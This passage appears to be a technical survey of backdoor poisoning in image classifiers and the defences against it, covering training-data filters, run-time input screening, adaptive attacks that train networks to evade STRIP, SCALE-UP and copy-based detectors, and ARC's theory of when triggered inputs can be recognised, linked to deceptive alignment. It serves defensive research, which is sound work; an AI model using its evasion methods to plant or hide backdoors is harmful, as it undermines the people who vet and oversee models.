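With 125 poisoned images, the two older methods made the backdoor stronger, because they removed mostly clean images and so raised the share of poisoned ones. In the three-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 123 of them using a robust covariance estimate, but only 37 with an ordinary estimate and none without whitening. Like spectral signatures, SPECTRE needs an estimate of how many images are poisoned.

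### When poisoned and clean examples don't separate

All three methods assume latent separability, meaning that the poisoned and clean examples of a class form separate groups in feature space. The training loss does not require this separation, because the loss is low whenever the network gives the poisoned images the target label.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests the spectral signatures method on poisoned images whose features hardly differ from those of the target class. In each test, the method searched a class already known to contain the 100 poisoned images and could flag 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them in its best result.

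*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares an ordinary blended trigger with one designed to reduce the separation, each with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Beatrix, which compares the correlations between activations with those of trusted images, caught 96.2% of the ordinary poison but only 40.8% of the modified kind. Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images during training, so that the network has trouble fitting anything except the poison. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. AGPD, which examines the gradients of the activations, still caught 97.0% of the modified poison, compared with 97.8% of the ordinary kind, so poison that is hard to detect by one measure can still be easy to detect by another.

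### A trigger as just another feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no measure can find poisoned examples without some assumption about the data or the attack. A new measure might find poison that an old one misses, but it would still need such an assumption. Methods from robust statistics can identify bad data because they assume something about the good data, for instance that they follow a normal distribution, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

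Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Networks trained on these data tended to classify other things in hats as cats. This is a working backdoor, but an honest collection could also contain cats in hats, and a detector with access only to the images, labels and network couldn't tell the difference. They also give two examples of natural triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer".

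Tao and colleagues tested activation clustering on the natural triggers they found in untampered networks. They added images with these triggers to sets of clean images and scored how well each set divided into two clusters. The mixed sets scored no higher than clean images alone, and many clean sets scored higher.

Khaddaj and colleagues support their argument with examples, not a formal proof of impossibility. The argument also concerns a defender who has only the data. An owner who knows who supplied each image, or who has a few trusted images, can use that information. But the argument explains why each defence fails against some attack. The spectral signatures method relies on separation between poisoned and clean examples, and Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. An attacker who knows what a defence relies on can try to violate that condition.

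### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when exactly k of the training images have it. The margin is the score of the labelled class minus the highest other score. The feature's strength is

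s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps the network with the others. They assume that the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature that occurs in equally many images.

The assumption follows partly from what an attacker wants. Without poison, the network shouldn't give triggered images the target label, so g(0) is low. With all the poison, it should, so g is high at the end and must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one. However, this doesn't show that g rises steeply at the k where the detector measures it.

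To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From the results, they estimate a weight W(z, i) for every pair of training images, which says how much including image i raises the margin on image z. For a group of images that share a feature, the strength is then approximately

(average weight of the group's images on one another) − (average weight of all other images on the group)

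Training on one poisoned image helps the network learn the others much more than training on a clean image does, because the poisoned images share a trigger. The detector therefore looks for the group with the largest difference between how much its own images and the images outside it help the network learn the group. Finding the best group would take too long, so the detector runs a local search from 1,000 random starting points for each of ten group sizes between 10 and 5,120. Khaddaj and colleagues then remove the 10% of images that appear most often in the groups found, counting appearances in small groups more heavily, and retrain the network.

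The table gives the attack success rate after each defence for four of the eight attacks tested. ISPL, an earlier method by Jin and colleagues, assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 87.94% | 73.78% | 87.67% | 0.70% | 0.81% |
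| Wrong labels, 5% | 96.38% | 95.40% | – | 0.67% | 1.44% |
| Correct labels with adversarial perturbation, 5% | 58.57% | 0.67% | 46.78% | 0.66% | 0.77% |
| Correct labels, no perturbation, 10% | 50.62% | 24.72% | 44.14% | 26.07% | 3.42% |

The new detector's main advantage over ISPL was against the two clean-label attacks without adversarial perturbations. Against the other six attacks, ISPL did slightly better and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the new detector. Khaddaj and colleagues used the published code for SPECTRE, but their poor result with it contradicts the results of Hayase and colleagues. This may be because the two studies used different networks and amounts of poison.

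The method also requires a lot of computation. Training the 100,000 networks takes about a day on 16 graphics processors for each dataset. The assumption also failed at first for the second attack in the table. Half of the training set already contained so much poison that one more poisoned example made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The AUROC was 0.61, even when Khaddaj and colleagues calculated the strengths from the known set of poisoned images. Training on random 30% subsets raised it to 0.99. They noticed the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, which the owner of a training set wouldn't know.

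Another objection is that the method removes images even from a clean dataset. Every dataset has a strongest feature, and the method removes a fixed share of images without first testing whether any were poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues would reply that a stronger natural feature is just as useful to an attacker as a planted one. That is a good reason to make the network rely less on the feature, but an owner may not want to discard the unpoisoned photographs that contain it.

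### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Spectral signatures are still in use. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts them to models that process program code. Poisoning 1% of the data was enough to attack these models with a 100% success rate.

Other methods measure how quickly the network learns each example. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that poisoned examples often reach a low loss early in training, and that Anti-Backdoor Learning uses this to isolate and then unlearn them. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that some clean images reach an equally low loss, so no fixed threshold separates clean from poisoned images exactly. Its method deliberately strengthens the backdoor by training a network on the half of the data with the lowest loss and making it unlearn the rest, so that the poisoned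 images stand out more clearly. The owner then filters them out and trains the final network on the remaining data.

Yang and colleagues report the most detailed recent figures. Their detector, SCR, uses 30 trusted images per class. For each suspect image, it finds the weighted average of the trusted images' features that is closest to the suspect image's features, then subtracts that average from them. The remainder excludes much of the ordinary variation within the class, such as the difference between a sitting bird and a flying one. SCR then looks for a shift u shared by many of the remainders in a class. It flags a class only if its shift is far larger than is typical of the other classes. Within a flagged class, it removes the images whose remainders extend further along u than those of trusted images normally do.

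The table compares SCR with SPECTRE and two detectors from 2025, PSBD and FLARE, on CIFAR-10. PSBD checks how predictions change when the owner randomly switches off neurons, and FLARE searches the activations of several layers. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images caught, followed by the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Backdoor and poisoning rate | SPECTRE | PSBD | FLARE | SCR |
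|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 1% | 94.80% / 0.05% | 100% / 11.31% | 7.00% / 0.20% | 98.20% / 1.02% |
| Blended, 1% | 99.80% / 0.00% | 91.80% / 21.30% | 97.80% / 0.00% | 100% / 1.12% |
| Blended with reduced separation, 1% | 83.40% / 0.17% | 90.40% / 21.51% | 1.00% / 9.90% | 98.60% / 3.57% |
| WaNet, 5% | 53.64% / 2.44% | 98.96% / 22.69% | 1.40% / 9.32% | 99.92% / 1.37% |
| Faint stripes (SIG), 1% | 99.80% / 0.00% | 2.60% / 19.28% | 97.00% / 0.00% | 100% / 1.72% |
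| Average of 12 backdoors | 85.95% / 3.09% | 74.07% / 19.94% | 41.25% / 10.25% | 99.71% / 1.96% |

On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned, SCR caught more than 99.8% on average and wrongly flagged less than 0.5%. It flagged nothing in the unpoisoned datasets.

Yang and colleagues ran all the detectors themselves, and the comparison isn't entirely even. They gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, while FLARE had no trusted images. FLARE's 7% on a simple BadNets trigger is so low that its settings may not have suited the test.

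A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still discard many clean images. For the blended trigger with reduced separation, SCR caught 493 of 500 poisoned images but also flagged about 1,770 clean ones, so only about one flagged image in five was poisoned. Still, removing the flagged images and retraining left the average attack success rate below 1% on all three datasets and clean accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of that of a network trained on the original data.

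An experiment by Yang and colleagues illustrates Khaddaj and colleagues' argument. When SCR searched every class without first comparing the classes, it caught just as much poison, but its average false-alarm rate rose to between 47% and 63%. Clean classes have shared shifts too, so SCR identifies the poisoned class by its unusually large shift. That comparison assumes the attacker chose a single target class. With several targets, the poisoned classes might no longer stand out, as happened with Neural Cleanse. Yang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

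## Screening inputs while the classifier is in use

An owner who buys a trained network usually has no training set to clean, but can still check each input as it arrives and reject suspicious ones. The check has to be quick and work without a sample of the trigger. Most detectors perturb either the input or the network and measure how stable the prediction is.

### Blending the input with other images

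A BadNets trigger is useful to an attacker because it works on any image. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to detect triggers. If a yellow square makes a network read every stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the network will probably still predict a speed-limit sign after its owner lays a photograph of a different sign over the picture. Without the square, the prediction depends on which sign the owner added.

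STRIP blends the incoming image with N clean images, one at a time, and runs every blend through the network. If pₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i for blend n, the entropy of that blend is

Hₙ = −Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

and the input's score H is the average of Hₙ over all N blends. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. With ten classes it can reach 3.32, when all of them are equally likely. STRIP flags the input if H is below a threshold.

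For example, take a photograph of a ship, with and without a trigger for the class "horse", and blend each version with three clean images. The probabilities are for ship, cat and horse, in that order.

| Blend | Clean ship | Entropy | Ship with trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | 0.01, 0, 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.50 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.47 | 0, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.14 |
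| Average | | 0.99 | | 0.07 |

To set the threshold, the owner measures the entropy of some clean images, assumes the scores are normally distributed, and picks the value below which 1% of them should fall. In one of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the threshold was 0.28. STRIP would let the clean ship through and flag the other one.

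The formula doesn't compare the blends with one another. If a network confidently classified three blends as "cat", "truck" and "frog", the score would be 0, even though the prediction changed every time. So STRIP relies on blending to make the network unsure, not just to change its answer.

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, with 100 blends per image. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, STRIP caught every triggered image at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. On handwritten digits with a small square in the corner, it missed 1.85% of the triggered images at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 0.75% at a rate of 3%. Gao and colleagues write that a false alarm rate of 1% always kept the misses below 1%, but their table contradicts this.

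The method needs a few clean images and the predicted probabilities, but not the weights. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs and added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 that classification took, though a network can process the blends in parallel.

STRIP is less reliable against triggers that work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained a network that labelled triggered images from seven classes as "horse" 98.20% of the time, but did so for only 19.7% of triggered ships and 12.4% of triggered trucks. The prediction of such a network depends on the rest of the picture as well as the trigger, so blending in another image can change it. The scores of clean and triggered images then overlapped, and Gao and colleagues left this kind of backdoor to future work.

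### Brightening the input

Some online services return only a label, without probabilities. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, designed a detector for this case. It builds on the earlier finding that a brighter trigger works at least as well as the original. The owner doesn't know where the trigger is, so SCALE-UP brightens the whole image. It multiplies every colour value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, and cuts anything above 1 back to 1. The score is

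S(x) = share of the factors n for which C(n · x) = C(x)

where C(x) is the predicted label. A value of 0.15 becomes 0.45, then 0.75, and then stays at 1, so much of the picture turns white. A clean image usually loses its label along the way. If a triggered image keeps the label "horse" at four of the five factors, it scores 0.8.

On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP had an average AUROC of 0.928 over six kinds of backdoor without using any clean images. With 100 clean images per class, the owner could correct for some classes tolerating brightening better than others, and the average rose to 0.933. STRIP averaged 0.758 in the same test, even though it could use the predicted probabilities. On class-specific triggers, which STRIP tends to miss, SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.971 and STRIP had 0.617.

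Guo and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a much simpler model than a neural network, in the limit where the training set contains as many poisoned images as clean ones. Their experiments used neural networks with poisoning rates of 5% to 10%, so they are better evidence than the theorem.

They report that the detector may do badly if the backdoor works poorly, and that it can fail on simple datasets such as handwritten digits and traffic signs, perhaps because the network has fitted the clean images so closely that these images keep their labels too. In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out another weakness. Colour values can't exceed 1, so a white square can disappear when its surroundings turn white, while a clean image made up of black and white pixels doesn't change and so looks suspicious.

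Hou and colleagues tested SCALE-UP against a BadNets backdoor. It flagged 29% of clean images from ordinary classes and 73% of clean images from the target class, although its AUROC was 0.962.

### Comparing the network with altered copies

Hou and colleagues avoid the limit on colour values by amplifying the network instead of the image. Their detector alters the batch normalisation layers found in many image networks, which multiply activations by a learned factor and add a learned constant. It makes five copies of the network and multiplies both the factor and the constant by 1.5 in the last few of these layers, altering one more layer in each successive copy. An input's score is the average probability that the copies assign to the label the original network chose. The detector treats a score above 0.9 as suspicious.

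The owner alters more layers of the copy until it misclassifies more than 60% of a set of 100 clean images. The copy then tends to change the labels of clean inputs but keeps those of triggered inputs. The average AUROC was 0.992 on CIFAR-10, 0.969 on traffic signs and 0.990 on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes.

According to a theorem by Hou and colleagues, enough amplification pushes any input towards the target class. Clean images of that class should therefore keep their label and cause false alarms, but how often this happened depended on the trigger. The detector flagged 0.2% of them with a BadNets trigger, 18% with a blended trigger and 69% with WaNet's warps. If a WaNet backdoor targeted "horse", the detector would flag most clean images of horses.

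Another way to alter a copy of the network is to make it unlearn its normal task. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) briefly retrains the copy in small steps on about 2,000 clean images, each labelled as the next class on the list. The copy soon gets most clean images wrong but still responds to the trigger, probably because retraining on clean images hardly changes the neurons that detect the trigger.

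Xie and colleagues retrain another copy on the same images with correct labels, which keeps its clean accuracy and weakens the backdoor. If the original network assigns an input x to class y, the score is

(probability of y in the correctly retrained copy) / (probability of y in the mislabelled copy)

and a low score is suspicious. Suppose the original network classifies a triggered cat as "dog". The correctly retrained copy might give "dog" a probability of 0.2 and the mislabelled copy 0.9, for a score of 0.22. For a clean cat that the original network recognises, the two probabilities of "cat" might be 0.95 and 0.05, for a score of 19.

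The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.990 over 12 kinds of backdoor, and the lowest was 0.961. On the full ImageNet collection, with about 6,000 clean images, the AUROC was at least 0.999 in every test. But with a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, it fell to about 0.95 when Xie and colleagues had only 400 clean images and to 0.90 when they had only 200.

They also measured how much each detector lowers accuracy on clean images when the network has not been tampered with, counting every rejected image as an error. Accuracy was 94.1% without a detector, 93.1% with their own, 84.8% with STRIP and 77.0% with SCALE-UP. A stricter threshold for rejecting images would reduce the loss but let more triggered images through.

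### Results from different laboratories

The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10. Guo's, Hou's and Xie's groups all tested STRIP and SCALE-UP on some of the same kinds of backdoor, so those columns show the range of their results. The last two columns contain only figures reported by the inventors of those methods. SSBA, which some papers call ISSBA, makes a different faint trigger for each image.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | Amplified copies | Retrained copies |
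|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.93–0.99 | 0.96–0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blended | 0.45–0.47 | 0.64–0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| WaNet | 0.47–0.50 | 0.66–0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| SSBA | 0.36–0.68 | 0.72–0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 0.40 | 0.70 | – | 1.00 |

STRIP detects patch triggers, but in later tests it did no better than guessing on most triggers that cover the whole image. Gao and colleagues had found otherwise in one of their own tests, which blended a Hello Kitty image into the inputs at 30% strength. The highest score for a triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest for a clean one was 0.0035, so STRIP separated the two groups perfectly, though by a small margin. A fainter trigger in the later tests may explain the difference, since the image that STRIP blends into each input would obscure it more easily.

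Guo and colleagues, who developed SCALE-UP, reported its highest score on WaNet, 0.92, while the other two groups got 0.67 and 0.66. Tests by other groups on their own backdoors may reveal similar weaknesses in the two detectors in the last columns. Both detectors also need the classifier's weights, which customers of an online service don't have.

### Ordinary adversarial examples

A gradient attack on an undefended network often stops just past a class boundary, where a little noise can push the image back across. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, use this to detect ordinary adversarial examples. They add random noise to an input, record how much each neuron's output changes, and pass the changes to a small classifier trained on clean and adversarial images.

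They compared this with two older methods. One makes random changes to the network and counts how often the label changes. The other measures how easily a further attack can change the label, on the assumption that this takes less effort for an adversarial example than for a clean image. The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 for projected gradient attacks and for JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount.

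| Signal | Projected gradient attack | JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron changes under noise | 0.989 | 0.910 |
| Label changes in altered networks | 0.874 | 0.968 |
| Ease of a further attack | 0.901 | 0.989 |

Like the backdoor detectors, these methods disturb the input or the network, but they flag inputs whose predictions change too easily. STRIP, SCALE-UP and the method that uses amplified copies instead flag inputs whose predictions change too little. An ordinary adversarial example would therefore probably pass all three, because blending or brightening destroys its finely tuned perturbation. An input with a robust trigger would pass a detector that flags only unstable predictions.

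In their work on alternative triggers, Abad and colleagues assume that most small changes leave a triggered image in the target class, because attackers need triggers meant for real use to survive JPEG compression and resizing. They say "most" because a small change can remove a faint trigger.

Not every trigger behaves this way. Guo and colleagues replaced the brightening in SCALE-UP with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was still 0.939 for BadNets, so images with patch triggers were more stable than clean ones. But it was 0.497 for WaNet and 0.421 for SSBA. The SSBA images were, if anything, less stable than clean ones, much like ordinary adversarial examples. Conversely, a gradient attack that continues well beyond the decision boundary can produce an adversarial example that noise hardly affects.

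Pu and colleagues observed the effect of a patch directly in a network whose trigger was a white 5-by-5 square. With noise of up to 8 brightness levels, the neurons' outputs changed less for triggered images than for clean ones. With noise of up to 256 levels, which made both kinds of image unrecognisable, the outputs changed more for triggered images. Presumably the square causes strong activations that vanish when the noise destroys it.

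Universal perturbations and adversarial patches are harder to categorize, because a detector that looks for unusually firm predictions might catch them even though they don't rely on a planted backdoor. Xie and colleagues tested their detector on an untampered network, using a natural trigger that worked on 99.2% of images. The AUROC was 0.923, lower than for any of the 12 planted backdoors in their main test but far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

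### Sorting three kinds of input

To test directly whether a detector can distinguish backdoor inputs from ordinary adversarial examples, researchers could give a single backdoored network both kinds, along with clean images. The detector would have to identify the type of each image. Such experiments seem to be rare.

*Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) tests four methods for detecting adversarial examples on both adversarial and backdoor inputs, within a single framework. It reports that the methods detect backdoor inputs better than adversarial examples, and it attributes the differences between the two kinds of input to the attacks that produce them. This supports the idea that one method can help against both, but separating each kind from clean images is easier than telling the two apart.

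Pu and colleagues also cover both kinds, but in separate experiments with different procedures. For adversarial examples, they train a classifier on known attacks. For backdoors, where the owner has no triggered images to learn from, they divide the neuron changes for a whole set of images into two clusters. This clustering gave F1 scores above 0.998 for four kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. F1 combines the share of triggered images caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so these scores can't be compared with the AUROC figures for adversarial examples. The paper is still a draft, and its to-do list includes a more detailed account of the results.

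Clustering can't detect the first triggered input to arrive, because it needs a collection that already contains enough of them to form a group. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, use a similar approach on records of network traffic. They compute how much each feature of a record contributes to the prediction, cluster the records by these contributions, and look for features that matter far more in one cluster than in the largest one. In their experiments, having the trigger in 1% of the records was enough. An expert still has to decide whether an unusual feature is a planted trigger or a natural quirk of the data.

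A screening rule could sort inputs into three groups by using noise at two strengths. An input that changes its label under slight noise would count as an ordinary adversarial example, and one that keeps its label even under heavy blending would count as triggered. This might work for patches, but the results for WaNet and SSBA suggest that it would missort many inputs with faint triggers. The trapdoor detector described earlier makes the distinction even less clear, because it catches ordinary gradient attacks by their resemblance to a planted backdoor.

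### How researchers test backdoor defences

High scores on CIFAR-10 are common in research on backdoor defences. In *The Last Line of Defense*, a 2025 survey, Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on these defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences in AI and security. The papers cover every type of defence, from cleaning training data to screening inputs.

More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Most tests used simple, visible patches and wrong labels. Few used clean-label attacks, and even fewer included an attacker who knew about the defence. Few papers reported running time or memory use, which matter a great deal for a detector that has to check every input.

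Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, with five attacks on three datasets and four types of network. How well a defence worked depended strongly on the set-up, and good results on small images often didn't carry over to harder datasets. They say the drop in performance was large enough to contradict published claims.

The survey found that STRIP is the second most common baseline for new defences. It does about as well as guessing on warped or blended triggers, so beating it on those is weak evidence that a new method works well. The detectors discussed here were tested somewhat better than most. Xie and colleagues used the full ImageNet collection, and the papers introducing STRIP, SCALE-UP and both detectors based on altered copies each include a test against at least one attack designed to evade the method.

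### When the attacker knows the detector

An attacker who controls the training can teach the network to behave normally under the detector's test. Against STRIP, Gao and colleagues blended triggered images with clean ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data. Triggered images then scored about as high as clean ones, while the trigger by itself still worked 99.95% of the time. But clean images' scores also rose, to more than 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32. An owner who knew what scores to expect would notice a problem with the network, but could no longer use STRIP to identify which inputs had the trigger.

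Guo and colleagues did much the same to SCALE-UP. They added brightened triggered images with their original labels to the training data, so that the trigger worked only at normal brightness. SCALE-UP's AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.467. Moderate random noise considerably reduced the new backdoor's success rate, so an owner could add noise to every input as a further defence. The attacker could respond by including noisy triggered images in the training data.

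The detectors based on altered copies held up better. Hou and colleagues trained backdoored networks to stay accurate on clean images after amplification. For BadNets, the AUROC remained at 0.986 or higher, which they attribute to the detector's layer selection, since it usually picked different layers from those the attacker had prepared. For WaNet, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to as low as 0.819. The lowest figure came from the setting that gave evasion the least weight in training, so an attacker who tuned the method more carefully might reduce detection further.

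Xie and colleagues left the network unchanged and adjusted the trigger at the time of use so that the mislabelled copy responded to it as little as possible. This reduced the AUROC to 0.870, but the attack then succeeded only 73.5% of the time, even without a detector.

Detection generally gets worse when the attacker knows which signal the detector uses, sometimes falling to chance, though the attacker often has to accept a weaker or more fragile trigger in return. The size of the drop depends on how hard the attacker tries. The people who designed the detectors also designed all these attacks, so the AUROC figures, like published robust accuracy, are best read as upper limits that a more determined attacker may lower.

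## When a triggered input can be recognised in principle

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center asked whether any detector could work against every attacker, including one who knows how the detector works. They turned the question into a game with exact rules and worked out when the defender can win.

### The rules of the game

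The functions in the game answer 0 or 1, and both players know which family they come from, for instance all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks an original function f from the family and a distribution D of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same family. It must answer differently from f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of the inputs from D.
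4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh ordinary input or f* with the trigger.

The defender sees the function's full description, can run the function on random inputs from D, and must accept or reject the input. A family is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does. Random guessing is right half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 means there is no defence.

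### Why chance draws the trigger

An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that disagree on a single input and use that input as x*. Either function could be the original, so no one could tell which of the two answers was planted.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, and each function in the family outputs 1 on exactly one of them. The attacker picks the f that outputs 1 on input 7, and then input 500 is drawn at random as the trigger. Since f outputs 0 on 500, f* has to output 1 there. The defender can reject every input that gets a 1, which fails only when the input drawn is 7.

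If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, they could choose an f that outputs 1 on 500 and an f* that outputs 1 on a different input. The backdoored function would then output 0 on its trigger, as honest functions do on almost every input, so the defender could only guess.

### Judging an input instead of a whole model

These results are consistent with those of Goldwasser and colleagues, who construct backdoored models that no efficient test can distinguish from untampered ones. In their setting, the tester has to judge the model without knowing which inputs the attacker will use. Here the defender has the suspect input and only has to decide whether the original function would have answered differently. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls the first task static detection and the second dynamic detection.

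Triggered inputs can reveal an attack even if inspecting the model doesn't. In Goldwasser and colleagues' random-features construction, the attacker creates every triggered input by adding the same secret vector. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a model owner who logs inputs might notice the same shift recurring in unrelated inputs.

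An owner can also try to compute the right answer without deciding whether the input is triggered. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) develops this approach for functions that are close to linear or polynomial. For example, a linear function satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, so the owner can pick r at random and query the model on x + r and r, neither of which is likely to be a trigger.

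### VC dimension

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and the family's flexibility. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the family can give every possible combination of labels.

Suppose the inputs are numbers and each function outputs 1 at or above some threshold and 0 below it. A single input can get either label, but no threshold gives 1 to 3 and 0 to 8, so the VC dimension is 1. If each function outputs 1 only inside one interval, two inputs can get all four combinations of labels, but three inputs in increasing order can't get 1, 0, 1, so the VC dimension is 2. With up to two intervals, it is 4. According to ARC, the VC dimension for neural networks is similar to the number of parameters.

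Christiano and colleagues prove that for a family of VC dimension d, the best possible confidence lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε

except that it never drops below 0.5. With d = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is between 0.85 and 0.9955. Reliable defence is therefore possible exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

The upper limit comes from an attacker who takes d inputs for which every combination of labels is possible, labels them at random, and then flips the trigger's label. The labels are still random after the flip, so the defender cannot learn anything about the trigger's label from the others.

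### Taking a vote

The lower limit comes from a defence that trains new functions on the suspect function's outputs. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and the family consists of functions that output 1 on at most two intervals. The original function outputs 1 from 301 to 600. The randomly drawn trigger is 850, and the attacker adds it as a second interval, which changes the function's output on one input in 1,000.

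The defender receives f* and the input 850, for which f* outputs 1. They draw 200 random inputs, label them with f*, and fit a new function to them, using as few and as short intervals as possible. About 82% of samples this size don't include 850, and in those cases no label in the sample requires the new function to output 1 there. The defender repeats this with fresh samples.

| Sample | Includes 850? | Where the new function answers 1 | Vote on 850 |
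|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 303–597 | 0 |
| 2 | No | 302–600 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 301–595 and 850 | 1 |
| 4 | No | 309–599 | 0 |
| 5 | No | 304–592 | 0 |

The vote is four to one for 0, but f* returned 1, so the defender rejects the input. On 450, all five new functions return the same output as f*. The method can raise false alarms near the edge of an interval. For example, if the defender had received the original function with the input 302, similar samples would have produced three votes for 0, although the correct answer is 1.

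For every family, the proof uses samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, small enough that at least four in five contain no altered inputs. It also needs a learner that, given m − 1 examples, predicts the label of a random input with an error rate of at most d/m, and such a learner exists for every family. Here d is 4 and m is 201, so the error rate is at most 2%, and with enough votes the defender wins at least 94% of the time. This guarantee holds for the trigger only because the trigger was drawn at random from the ordinary inputs.

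Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that needs no retraining. The defender draws one alternative function h with probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · |h − f′|)

where f′ is the function received, |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and P(h) is a starting weight. The defender rejects the input if h and f′ disagree on it. With m = 1,000, a function that disagrees with f′ on 0.1% of inputs keeps 37% of its starting weight, while one that disagrees on 1% keeps less than 0.005%.

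The defence must draw a function from a neighbourhood narrow enough that most functions in it agree with f, but wide enough that replacing f with f* barely changes the neighbourhood. The replacement changes the probability of drawing any function h by a factor of at most exp(2mε). With well-chosen starting weights, this defence's guarantee is weaker than that of voting by only a logarithmic factor.

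### A defender with limited time

The learner in the voting proof can take exponential time. An efficient defence must run in time polynomial in the input length n and 1/δ. Christiano and colleagues require this only when ε is below some polynomial limit, since no method works when ε is large.

A family of functions that is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable can also be defended efficiently, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to train the voters. Efficiently PAC learnable means that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in the family from random labelled examples, to any desired accuracy and with any desired confidence.

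A family of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a family of 2ⁿ functions whose answers are all random. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by accepting every input. The example is contrived, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no natural family with this property.

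Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that these circuits can be learned from a polynomial number of examples, but that the known general method takes exponential time. Voting would therefore work given enough computing time. Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence exists for them, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that two with the same behaviour look alike.

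In this construction, f is a scrambled circuit that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input. Once the attacker knows the trigger, x*, they "puncture" the key, making a version that works on every input except x* and gives no information about the bit for x*. They then build the backdoored circuit from the punctured key and the wrong bit for x*, and scramble that circuit too.

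A third circuit, with the punctured key and the correct bit, helps show why the defender can't recognise the triggered input. This circuit behaves exactly like f, so the two look alike after scrambling. It differs from f* only in the stored bit, and the punctured key doesn't help anyone work out which value is correct. An efficient defender therefore can't tell f* from f, and does barely better than guessing at random.

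The proof covers the worst case. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a circuit, and this kind of obfuscation is still too slow for practical attacks.

### Why decision trees are easier to defend than to learn

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can recognise a triggered input by running the tree on it once and seeing how deep the leaf is.

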